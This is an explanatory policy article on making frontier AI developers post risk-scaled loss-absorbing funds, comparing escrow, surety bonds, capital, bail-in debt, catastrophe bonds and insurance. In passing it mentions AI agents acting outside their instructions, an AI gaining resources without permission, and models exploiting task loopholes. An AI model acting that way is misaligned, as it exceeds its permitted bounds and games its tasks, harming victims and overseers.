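# Requiring AI developers to post loss-absorbing funds scaled to their assessed risk

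## What problem is a loss-absorbing requirement meant to solve?

Under a loss-absorbing requirement, a company must have money in place before anything goes wrong, so that losses fall on that money instead of on victims or taxpayers. Banks already have to finance part of their lending with capital, which is funding from owners that absorbs losses before creditors do, and the largest banks' own risk models help set how much they need. Some proposals would similarly require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to hold or post a sum that rises with the assessed risk of their models. The money could take the form of a bond, an escrow account, an insurance policy, capital, or debt whose holders agree in advance to take losses.

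Financial assurance is the general term for money, or a third party's promise to pay, that is in place before any harm occurs. The required amount is the sum the developer must provide under the rule, and it depends on an estimate of how likely and how large the harms from a model are. The developer is usually best placed to make this estimate, since it has the model, the test results and the staff. But once this self-assessment feeds into the required amount, a higher estimate costs the developer money. That could lead the developer to estimate more carefully, or give it a reason to understate the risk.

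The case for demanding money in advance starts from a weakness in the usual alternative, which is to let victims sue afterwards.

### When damages exceed assets

Liability is supposed to prevent accidents as well as make companies pay for them. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) gives the standard argument that a company that expects to pay for harm has a direct financial reason to look for risks and fix them before release. American policy in late 2026 relies on this incentive. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers AI agents that act outside their instructions. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make companies liable for such conduct.

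Even if lawmakers closed every gap of that kind, so that a court could order a developer to pay for all the harm its model caused, the developer could pay no more than it has.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof when it owns less than the damages a court could order it to pay. In Shavell's model a party spends *x* on care, and more care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

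*x + p(x) · h*

Now put the party under strict liability, meaning that it must pay for harm whether or not it was at fault, and give it assets *y* that are smaller than *h*. It will minimise something else:

*x + p(x) · y*

When deciding how much care to take, a party ignores any potential harm above *y*, the value of its assets. It therefore takes the same care whether the potential harm is five times its assets or five hundred times.

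A hypothetical developer has $20bn of assets and a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm. A precaution that costs $0.3bn a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $1bn a year to $0.5bn, so society would gain more than the precaution costs. But the developer can lose only its $20bn, so its own expected loss would fall from $0.2bn a year to $0.1bn. It would spend $0.3bn to save $0.1bn, so it declines. The precaution would be worthwhile for the developer only if it had more than $60bn at stake, because half a percent of $60bn is $0.3bn.

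The same gap distorts the decision whether to release the model. If the model earns the developer $0.6bn a year before any accident, and we ignore what users gain from it, the earnings don't cover the $0.3bn precaution plus the $0.5bn of harm expected even with it. But the developer skips the precaution and expects to pay only $0.2bn, so it expects a profit of $0.4bn from releasing the model.

The developer also won't buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be 1% of $100bn, or $1bn a year, and most of that would pay for losses that bankruptcy would otherwise shift to the victims. Shavell also concluded that judgment-proof parties have too little reason to insure. This is why the proposals involve compulsion.

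The $60bn figure depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the precaution has met its duty and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. The precaution saves it the whole $0.2bn of expected damages instead of half, so it would take the precaution with anything above $30bn at stake. Negligence therefore does better here, provided a court can tell what adequate care would have been. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks courts mostly can't. Its model bill summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims face an impossible burden of proof because the relevant design and safety choices are hidden inside a few companies.

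Posted money also achieves less when harm is hard to trace to the model. If strict liability applies but victims have only an even chance of proving that the model caused the harm, the precaution would save the developer $0.25bn a year with the full $100bn at stake, still less than its cost. If the money is paid out only after a court judgment, adding a funding requirement to weak liability law would leave this developer as careless as before. At least when a precaution is this expensive relative to its benefit, the developer would take it only under both a funding requirement and stronger liability law.

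It is uncertain how closely real developers resemble the one in the example. The $20bn represents everything the owners would lose in a bankruptcy, including the value of future business. For a highly valued company that figure could be much larger, and the problem would then begin at larger harms. Managers also have reputations to protect, and some lawmakers want to add criminal liability, which bankruptcy doesn't remove. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. Still, legislators have begun to plan for developers that cannot pay. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a product liability bill, a company that deploys someone else's AI system could ask a court to dismiss the claim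 against it only if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

### Paying victims, inducing care and revealing risk

A funding requirement could serve three different aims, and its supporters often have more than one in mind.

The most obvious aim is to pay victims. The money has to exist, there has to be enough of it, and the developer's other creditors must not be able to reach it first. It doesn't matter to the victims whose money it was.

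Whether loss-absorbing funds make a developer more careful depends almost entirely on whose money they are. In the illustration, the developer changes its behaviour when it has more than $60bn of its own to lose, or when someone else with money at risk can see whether it takes the precaution and charge it for not doing so.

Revealing information is the least familiar aim. Regulators and the public know little about how dangerous a given model is. If an insurer quotes a price for insuring the model, or a developer stakes money on its own estimate of the risk, outsiders learn something about what informed people believe, but only if the price or stake depends on those beliefs.

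A rule that does well on one of these can do badly on another. Suppose the developer above must buy full cover of $100bn at a flat premium of $1bn a year. Victims' compensation is now covered, but the precaution is worth nothing to the developer, because the insurer pays either way and the premium stays the same. The requirement has removed an incentive that was already weak, at $0.1bn a year. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. If the insurer can verify the precaution and cuts the premium by the $0.5bn that the precaution saves in expected claims, the developer buys the precaution, and victims have the same cover as before.

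Encouraging developers to take care can also conflict with getting accurate information from them. If the required amount rises with a developer's own risk estimate, the developer can post less by making its model safer, but it gets the same reduction for lowering the estimate without changing the risk. It is also penalised if its staff search harder for dangers and find some. A flat amount for every developer would remove the penalty on candour, but it would not show regulators which models are riskier, and a developer that made its model safer would still have to post the same amount.

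Despite these conflicts, a requirement could serve all three aims tolerably well. But because of them, a proposal to make developers post a bond is incomplete until it specifies who loses the money and whose risk estimate sets the amount.

### What developers assess and publish now

A sum scaled to risk needs, at a minimum, a probability and a size of loss. Developers mostly publish something else.

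The main document is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks usually define capability tiers, and when a model reaches a tier, the developer adds protections or holds back release. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones. Google DeepMind's framework used "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's policy paired capability thresholds with levels of safeguards. Developers also publish system cards or risk reports, which contain test results for particular models and an argument, largely in words, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

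A tier indicates whether a model has a particular ability. It doesn't measure how likely someone is to use that ability to cause a disaster this year, with safeguards in place, or how much harm the disaster would do. Two models in the same tier could therefore differ tenfold in expected harm.

Legislators have largely written this practice into law. The rewritten version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic capability, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and to summarise their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree another schedule. The Act does not require any of these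 documents to include a probability or a dollar figure.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, comes closest. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The licensed verifiers who would apply this test to the largest developers would have to consider probability and magnitude, as anyone setting a required amount of funds must, but they could still report their conclusion entirely in words.

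Both texts forbid false statements about risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception makes sense for a young science, but the range of reasonable estimates is wide, and a developer could defend a low one. This matters more once money depends on the estimate.

### What the law demands so far

The FRONTIER Act, the rewritten RAISE Act and Illinois bill SB3444 would make developers publish, report or pay, but none requires developers to insure or post funds against future harm. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill doesn't list such a requirement either.

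| Text | Harm in view | Payments it provides for | Duty to insure or post funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn in property damage | Up to $1m per violation per day for most breaches; up to $10m for defying an emergency order; registration fees | None |
| RAISE Act, rewritten (New York) | Same thresholds | Up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones; a share of the regulator's costs | None |
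| SB3444 (Illinois, as introduced) | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1bn in property damage | No penalty schedule | None |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or $1bn in property damage | Damages to victims and civil penalties | None in the summary |

The penalties in the first two texts are for failing to publish, report or comply. They don't increase with the harm caused, and they create no fund for victims. New York's maximum penalty of $3m is 0.3% of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under the same act. The fees pay for administration. New York has placed its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so its officials would have colleagues who set reserve requirements.

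As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB3444, 2026) would instead free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol. A merely negligent developer that met those conditions would owe nothing for such harms, so in the earlier illustration its gain from the $0.3bn precaution would fall from $0.1bn a year to zero.

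The Future of Life Institute's model bill has the opposite gap, because it establishes who must pay but not where the money will come from. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, let victims sue without proving a defect, and void contracts that push the cost onto smaller firms. The institute expects this to give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But it also assumes that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer can absorb. At that scale, strict liability runs into the limit that Shavell described, so the bill would also need a rule to secure the funds.

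Other proposals are public mainly through summaries and press accounts, which support weaker conclusions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws enacted in California (SB 53), New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic has presented its own draft bill to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (2026), that draft would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1bn in damage, and would allow the developer to pay the outside evaluators.

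On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). The reported provisions concern lawsuits, testing and the power to stop a release, though the full texts may include a funding clause.

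Earlier drafts show little sign that legislators tried a loss-absorbing requirement and dropped it. Obernolte and Trahan circulated the Great American AI Act in June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on that draft, Trahan's office described the safety requirements as transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, backed by civil penalties. The final California and New York laws don't show whether early versions included an insurance clause.

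The FRONTIER Act might narrow the options of states that wanted to add a loss-absorbing requirement. It would bar them from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Financial assurance isn't one of these areas, so a state could probably still require a flat bond. A bond scaled to risk would be harder to require, because the state would need a risk assessment to set the amount, and the bill would stop it from imposing new disclosure and audit duties to get one.

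## What forms could the money take, and who would lose it?

The developer in the illustration could cause $100bn of harm but pay its victims at most $20bn. Any further compensation must come from someone else, such as new investors, a guarantor, an insurer or the taxpayer. The possible instruments differ in who provides this money, whether any cash is available after a disaster, and whether the people who stand to lose the money can influence the developer beforehand.

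The $0.3bn precaution halves the 1% yearly risk, so it still pays for itself only if more than $60bn is at stake. Part of that money can belong to outsiders, provided they charge the developer less when it takes the precaution.

### Cash in escrow

Under an escrow rule, the developer deposits cash or government bonds with a custodian, who pays victims if a defined event, called a trigger, occurs. One example is the developer's failure to pay a court judgment. If no trigger occurs, the developer eventually gets its deposit back with interest. As long as the law keeps the deposit separate from the developer's other property, ordinary creditors can't claim it before victims do.

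The developer bears the loss, so escrow creates no moral hazard. But a developer that moves $10bn of its $20bn into escrow still has only $20bn to lose, so it still skips the precaution. The deposit only stops it from spending the $10bn, or paying it out to shareholders, before an accident. To change the decision, the owners would have to put in more than $40bn of new money. They could otherwise have kept that money out of the victims' reach, because shareholders aren't personally liable for a company's debts.

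Escrow is also expensive, since developers can't spend locked-up money on chips. If the owners expect 15% a year from investing in the business and the escrowed money earns 4% in government bonds, they will see $10bn in escrow as costing them $1.1bn a year, more than the $1bn of harm expected from the model. That overstates the cost, because part of the 15% compensates for business risks that government bonds don't carry. But the owners' view of the cost does explain why developers would rather have someone else put up the money.

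### Surety bond

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, the surety company, to pay if a firm doesn't meet its obligation. The developer pays a yearly fee for the promise. If a court awards damages and the developer doesn't pay, the surety company pays the victims up to the bond's limit. The developer must then repay the surety company in full, whereas an insurer would absorb the loss. This duty to repay preserves the developer's incentive to prevent harm, and the surety company mostly has to judge whether the developer could repay.

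Surety bonds are poorly suited to harm larger than the developer's assets. Suppose a surety company promises $30bn and takes the developer's $20bn as collateral. After a disaster, it pays the victims $30bn, keeps the collateral and loses $10bn, which is the amount the victims receive beyond what they could have collected from the developer alone. A careful surety company would avoid that loss by declining the business or demanding $30bn of collateral. With full collateral, the bond is little more than an escrow account with a fee. Surety bonds are more useful when the developer has the money but is unwilling to pay.

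### Capital

Capital works differently from both, and the word misleads people, because it sounds like a pot of money.

A bank that has lent out $1,000bn might have raised $60bn of it from its owners, $30bn from holders of long-term bonds, and $910bn from depositors and other creditors. If borrowers fail to repay $50bn, the loans are worth $950bn. The bank still owes $940bn, so the owners' share falls from $60bn to $10bn, and the bank can still pay everyone else in full. The bank had lent out the owners' $60bn along with the deposits, rather than keeping it in a vault. Capital describes where a firm's money came from, and it absorbs losses because the owners have no right to repayment.

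Regulators scale the requirement to risk by weighting the assets. A safe government bond might have a weight of zero and an ordinary company loan a weight of 100%, so $1,000bn of assets could count as $500bn of risk-weighted assets. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026), in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, give the rule under Basel III, the international standard for bank capital:

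*capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ required ratio*

For some assets, banks may calculate the weights with internal models, which are risk models that a regulated firm builds itself and that help determine its own requirement. A separate leverage ratio, which ignores the weights, is a backstop in case they are too low.

The required ratio has two layers, a minimum and buffers on top of it. A bank may use up its buffers in a bad year, but regulators then restrict what it can pay shareholders until it has rebuilt them. If it falls below the minimum, they treat it as no longer viable and take charge of winding it up or restructuring it. The largest banks also face a surcharge, usually between 1% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, because their failure would hurt more people. Baudino and colleagues collected figures for 29 such banks in seven jurisdictions and found average total requirements ranging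 from almost 12% of risk-weighted assets in one jurisdiction to almost 17% in another.

Some people want to apply this approach to AI, and one illustrative scale sets a developer's reserve as a percentage of its revenue from selling a model's output. The reserve would be 1–3% for narrow models whose output is mostly provable, 5–10% for general models that have passed outside testing, and 20–35% or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can check. Investors would expect the reserve to reduce future earnings, so a developer could raise its market value by making its models easier to verify.

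The percentages are placeholders, and revenue is an awkward basis for setting the reserve. A model that a developer uses only for its own research earns no such revenue, so it would need no reserve, even though New York's RAISE Act treats internal use as a possible source of catastrophic risk.

Critics also question the comparison with banks. Banks hold capital because they lend money and their failure damages the financial system directly, whereas the worst harms from AI would be deaths and lost livelihoods. Supporters reply that money is the tool policymakers have available, and that competition is pushing developers into risks much as it pushed bank traders before 2008. They add that the threat of fines wouldn't lead a developer to set money aside, because idle reserves lower its return on equity.

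Putting a price on risk is defensible, but a capital ratio may not do so. Suppose a developer has raised $50bn by selling shares, has no debt, and has spent $40bn on chips and data centres. Its owners supplied all of its funding, so its capital is 100% of its assets. Even a requirement of 18% of assets, which would be severe for a bank, would not make it raise more capital.

The $50bn also might not be there after a disaster. When a bank fails, its assets lose value and the people who lent to it are hurt. An AI disaster would instead create an enormous new debt to strangers, and the developer would have to sell what it owns to pay them. After a disaster on that scale, governments might halt its models and customers might abandon the whole industry, so few companies would be buying used AI chips. If the $40bn of equipment sold for a quarter of its price, the developer would have $20bn left,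 including its cash. A regulator could demand more capital, but the owners could spend that on chips too.

Bank regulators handle this problem with separate liquidity rules, which govern what a bank holds instead of how it funds itself. A capital rule for developers would need a similar requirement. If that requirement made developers keep the money in safe assets that only victims could claim, the capital rule would be an escrow rule.

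One proposed warning system for models that labs use internally borrows the structure of the Basel bank capital rules, but its buffers consist of safety measures instead of money. These include the hours of adversarial testing completed and a score for how robust a model's alignment is. Faster growth in capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. This could make a disaster less likely, but it wouldn't provide compensation for victims if one happened.

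### Bail-in debt

Holders of bail-in debt lose their money, or have their debt converted into shares, when the issuer fails or reaches a set trigger. After the 2008 crisis, regulators wanted a large bank's investors to pay for its failure before taxpayers did, but they didn't want to require that all of the money come from shareholders.

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, set a standard for the loss-absorbing funds that the world's largest banks must have. Since 1 January 2022 these banks have needed equity and bail-in debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, according to Risk.net's glossary entry *Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC)*. The standard also requires at least 6.75% of the leverage ratio's exposure measure (FSB, 2015). AFME, a trade association for European financial markets, notes that banks must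 hold their ordinary capital buffers on top of the 18%, and that banks based in emerging markets have until 2028 to reach it.

The bank in the example has $500bn of risk-weighted assets, so the 18% requirement comes to $90bn. The leverage requirement, at 6.75% of $1,000bn, is only $67.5bn. Leaving the buffers aside, the bank meets both requirements with its $60bn of equity and $30bn of long-term bonds, provided the bonds are bail-in debt. If the bank then loses $70bn, its loans are worth $930bn and it owes $940bn. The authorities wipe out the shareholders, cancel $10bn of the bonds and turn the other $20bn into shares. The bank now owes $910bn against assets of $930bn, and can reopen under its new owners with $20bn of capital.

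No money entered the bank, and its loans were worth $930bn both before and after the write-down. The write-down made depositors safer by cancelling other people's claims on the bank.

Victims of an AI disaster would gain much less. Suppose a developer has $30bn of assets left and owes $10bn to bondholders and $100bn to victims. If everyone ranks equally, victims receive $27.3bn. If the bonds are bail-in debt and are fully written off, victims receive the full $30bn. The extra $2.7bn would otherwise have gone to the bondholders, and victims get it only once the assets are sold.

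Bail-in debt may be more valuable for its effect on behaviour. Suppose the developer in the original example borrows $50bn this way, on top of the $20bn its owners have at stake. Lenders who expect to lose everything in an accident would charge about $0.5bn a year for a 1% risk, and half that if they could see that the developer had taken the precaution. The precaution would then save $0.25bn in interest and $0.1bn in the owners' expected losses, more than its $0.3bn cost. If the lenders can't see what the developer does, or have already agreed a fixed rate, the precaution saves only the $0.1bn.

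Fixed interest rates are a problem because the debt has to be long-term. The FSB counts claims as loss-absorbing only if holders can't call them in at short notice, since lenders who could leave at the first bad news would withdraw their money before the bank needed it to absorb losses. Lenders to an AI developer would likewise have to stay through several generations of models, some much riskier than any that existed when the rate was set.

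### The Credit Suisse write-down

The best-known use of such debt is still before the courts. Credit Suisse had issued Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards a bank's capital and which the bank may cancel after an event defined in the contract. On 19 March 2023, as the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency takeover by UBS, the regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all of these bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16.5bn. UBS paid CHF 3bn for the bank, as WealthBriefingAsia reports, so the shareholders, who normally take losses first, kept something while the bondholders lost everything.

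About 3,000 investors appealed, and on 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a test case. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the event that the contract required for a write-down had not occurred. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on the day of the write-down, and the state's support only gave it access to cash. The court also held that the order had no adequate basis in Swiss law and that the emergency provision behind it was unconstitutional.

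On that reading, Credit Suisse had enough capital but too little cash. The write-down cut its debts by CHF 16.5bn without providing any cash to pay departing customers.

The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back. FINMA (2025), which describes the write-down as part of a package to stabilise the bank, said it would appeal. The think tank IISD reports in *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026) that the Federal Supreme Court has provisionally suspended the annulment, so the write-off remains in effect for now, and that bondholders have brought two claims against Switzerland under investment treaties. The remaining Swiss cases are on hold (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025).

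Two rulings in 2026 favoured the Swiss government. In July, Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026) reported that a US appeals court had rejected a suit against Switzerland because the state had acted as a regulator, not as a market participant. In October, the Federal Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), a commentary that welcomes the bonus ruling as support for the government, reported that the bond case was still pending on 22 October. The bond case also depends on the wording of a contract, so the bonus ruling is only weak evidence of how it will end.

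If the Credit Suisse AT1 bondholders win, someone may owe them CHF 16.5bn. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025) reports that UBS has said it should have no liability and has set nothing aside.

All this concerns a trigger based largely on a bank's capital position, which accountants measure by detailed rules. A trigger such as "the developer's model caused this disaster" would be far easier to dispute. The Swiss authorities could cancel the bonds first and defend the decision afterwards. But if an AI bond has to pay cash, investors could ask a court to freeze the money while they contest the trigger, and victims might wait for years. A law requiring such bonds would therefore have to specify who decides that the trigger has occurred, and whether payment goes ahead during an appeal.

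### Catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond solves the cash problem by keeping the money it raises in reserve. Investors pay their principal into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets as collateral, and the sponsor pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster occurs before the bond matures, some or all of the collateral goes to cover the losses. Otherwise, investors get their principal back. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

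AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor their own catastrophe bonds, and suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount a condition of a licence. The coupon would consist of a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices that does not exist yet. If a developer's practices got worse after the bonds were sold, its surcharge would rise, whereas a fixed rate would stay the same.

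The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of the bonds' principal each year and would demand a coupon of 10–14%, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. A high coupon strengthens the incentive to reduce risk, since a developer that halved its risk could save several times the reduction in expected losses. But the bonds would have to be large for this to matter. AI Frontiers envisages that each developer would pay about $10m a year at first. Halving that would save $5m a year, far less than the cost of a $300m precaution.

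The trigger could take three forms:

- **Court-awarded damages.** The payout matches the developer's legal responsibility, but victims wait for the litigation to end.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set threshold without permission. Payment is quick. The difficulty is choosing events that reliably indicate a catastrophe, because a harmless event could release the money and a terrible one could fail to.
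- **Total AI-related losses across the industry.** Nobody has to prove which company was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay for a careless one's accident.

The proposal also suggests a combination, in which the money moves into escrow when a measurable event occurs and a court then decides whether to release it. This protects the money early, but victims still have to wait for the court's decision.

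Investors like natural catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake rarely coincides with a stock market crash. An AI catastrophe would probably coincide with a fall in AI shares, so investors could lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests that they could offset this by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but investors might also stay away because they couldn't estimate the risk or didn't trust the trigger.

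A related design, the AI risk bond, would have each developer decide before the sale what event triggers a payout. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would set the yield. The main focus is existing systems, so the event could be a model exploiting a loophole in its task or confidently giving false answers where accuracy matters. The argument for letting developers choose is that AI systems behave too unpredictably for a regulator to write a lasting list of triggers.

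A small economic model supports the design. Call the system's impact on the world *Z*, where negative values are harm. Investors believe that *Z* follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with mean *μ* and spread *s*, and they lose their whole principal if *Z* falls to a threshold *τ* or below. The probability that they attach to losing it is then

*q = 1 / (1 + exp((μ − τ) / s))*

A safe asset would return *r* for every dollar invested. The bond returns *R* if the payout event doesn't happen and nothing if it does. In a competitive market *R* settles where investors are indifferent between the two:

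*(1 − q) · u(R) = u(r)*, with *u(w) = 1 − exp(−a · w)*

The function *u* represents investors who dislike risk, and a larger *a* means they dislike it more. Anything that raises *q* raises *R*, and if *q* is too high, no return will persuade them to invest. It follows that the yield falls when the expected impact *μ* improves, which rewards safety. The yield also falls when the spread *s* narrows, as long as the threshold lies below the mean. This second effect is meant to reward disclosure, assuming that investors who know more about a system are less uncertain about it.

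With a threshold ten units below the mean and a spread of two, *q* is about 0.7%. If the spread widens to three, *q* rises to about 3.4%. A developer could therefore save a lot by making investors less uncertain. But the second proposition holds the mean, *μ*, fixed. Disclosing a newly discovered danger would also lower *μ*, which could raise the yield.

The same formula shows a problem with letting developers choose the trigger. Only the gap *μ − τ* and the spread matter to investors. A developer can cut *q* from 0.7% to about 0.25% by making its system two units safer, or by leaving the system alone and setting the threshold two units lower, so that the bond pays out only for worse disasters. Supporters expect investors to demand higher yields for weak trigger definitions. That is plausible for vague definitions, which could cost investors their principal unexpectedly, but a narrow definition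 protects investors at the victims' expense. If the law required such bonds, developers would have a reason to choose triggers that would almost never be met, so a regulator would have to set or approve them.

Any catastrophe bond also needs a rule about who pays first. If the bond covers losses from the first dollar, a developer with $50bn of cover loses nothing in a $10bn accident, and has less reason to prevent one than if it had no bond. If the bond pays only after the developer has lost $20bn of its own money, the developer has as much to lose as it would without the bond.

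### Liability insurance

With liability insurance, the developer pays a premium, and the insurer pays victims up to the policy limit when the developer is legally liable. The insurer usually promises each customer more than it has collected from them, so it relies on most customers not having a disaster in the same year. Victims receive cash as long as the policy covers the harm and the insurer stays solvent.

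In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) examines when insurance makes accidents less likely despite moral hazard. Trout lists the ways an insurer can counter moral hazard, which are to leave part of each loss with the customer, adjust the premium to the customer's risk, inspect, insist on safety standards, and refuse to pay when the customer has broken the terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would have an interest in compulsory AI insurance, though the paper says the company didn't fund the research.

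The paper compares two kinds of mandate. The first would require many developers and users of AI to each carry about $100m of insurance against a wide range of harms. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and would do little to prevent other harms. Trout prefers the second, which would require only the few frontier developers to carry roughly $2bn or more of cover for specified catastrophic risks. Insurers couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would also need a high financial rating, such as an A or better from the rating agency AM Best, so that they would probably survive a claim.

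Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurance companies that insure only the firm that owns them. If the law accepted them, Trout expects that the largest AI companies would use their own. The parent company would still bear the loss, much as it does with escrow, so this wouldn't cause the usual moral hazard. But no outsider would have money at risk and a reason to examine the models. Victims could also be worse off than under escrow if the captive held little money or had lent it back to its parent.

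Even the better mandate would be hard to meet. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, for an annual premium of about 6–10% of the limit, but that cover much above $500m would probably be unavailable. Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a jointly owned insurer, and threatening to force the insurance industry to provide the cover if developers don't.

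A lower premium alone would not give the developer in the illustration enough reason to take the precaution. If a $2bn policy cost 10% of its limit, the developer would pay $0.2bn a year, and halving the risk would cut that by at most $0.1bn. With the $0.1bn saved on the developer's own assets, the precaution would save at most $0.2bn, less than its $0.3bn cost. An insurer could exert more pressure by refusing cover, since a developer that couldn't legally operate without it would have to accept the insurer's conditions.

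It is less clear how far an insurer would use that power. An insurer that can lose at most $2bn has no financial reason to treat a $100bn disaster as worse than a $2bn one. This is Shavell's problem again, but for the insurer rather than the developer. The insurer might still insist on the expensive precaution, because the developer pays for it. But if insurers were competing for the business, the developer could choose one that didn't insist on it.

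### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who puts up the money | Usual trigger | Who bears the loss | Cash for victims | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | Developer | Unpaid judgment or regulator's finding | Developer | Yes, up to the deposit | Keeps its own money at risk; raises the stake only if owners add new money |
| Surety bond | Surety company, which then claims it back | Developer fails to pay what it owes | Developer; surety company for what it can't recover | Yes, up to the bond's limit | Keeps its incentive, because it must repay |
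| Capital | Shareholders | None; losses reduce the owners' share automatically | Shareholders | Only if the developer can sell its assets | More to lose, but a developer funded by shares may already comply |
| Bail-in debt | Lenders, whose money the developer may have spent | Failure, or an event defined in the contract | Lenders, normally after shareholders | None from the write-down itself | Pays for risk through interest, if lenders can see the risk and adjust the rate |
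| Catastrophe bond | Investors, who pay in advance | Court award, measurable event or industry-wide losses | Investors | Yes, up to the collateral | Pays for risk through the coupon; moral hazard if the coupon is fixed |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | Developer becomes liable for a covered harm | Insurer up to the policy limit, developer above it | Yes, if the policy covers the harm and the insurer survives | Moral hazard, unless the insurer adjusts the premium, inspects or refuses cover |

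## How would a risk assessment be turned into a required sum?

A law that requires any of these instruments has to set an amount. Insurers and banks usually derive an amount from a risk assessment in five steps. They list the ways a loss could happen, give each a yearly probability and a dollar severity, combine these into a distribution of possible yearly losses, choose how rare a loss the money should cover, and set the amount equal to that loss.

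The first two steps follow a definition from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes it from Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and its consequences. Assessors have to estimate both the likelihood and the consequences before anyone can convert them into a sum of money.

The probability of harm depends on how the rule defines the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a single interaction with an AI system seldom causes harm, but the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year can be high. If each of a billion interactions in a year carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful interaction is about 63%. A fund that has to last a year should therefore be sized using the yearly probability.

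Severity depends on whether the rule counts harm or legal claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches, values each death or serious injury at $3m when it calculates how much insurance a launch company needs. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.6m in 2016 for judging safety rules. *FAA's Development of an Updated Maximum Probable Loss Method* (2017) explains that the launch calculation is based on what claimants could recover, whereas the department's figure reflects what people would pay to be safer. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would count as $30bn using the FAA's figure and $96bn using the department's.

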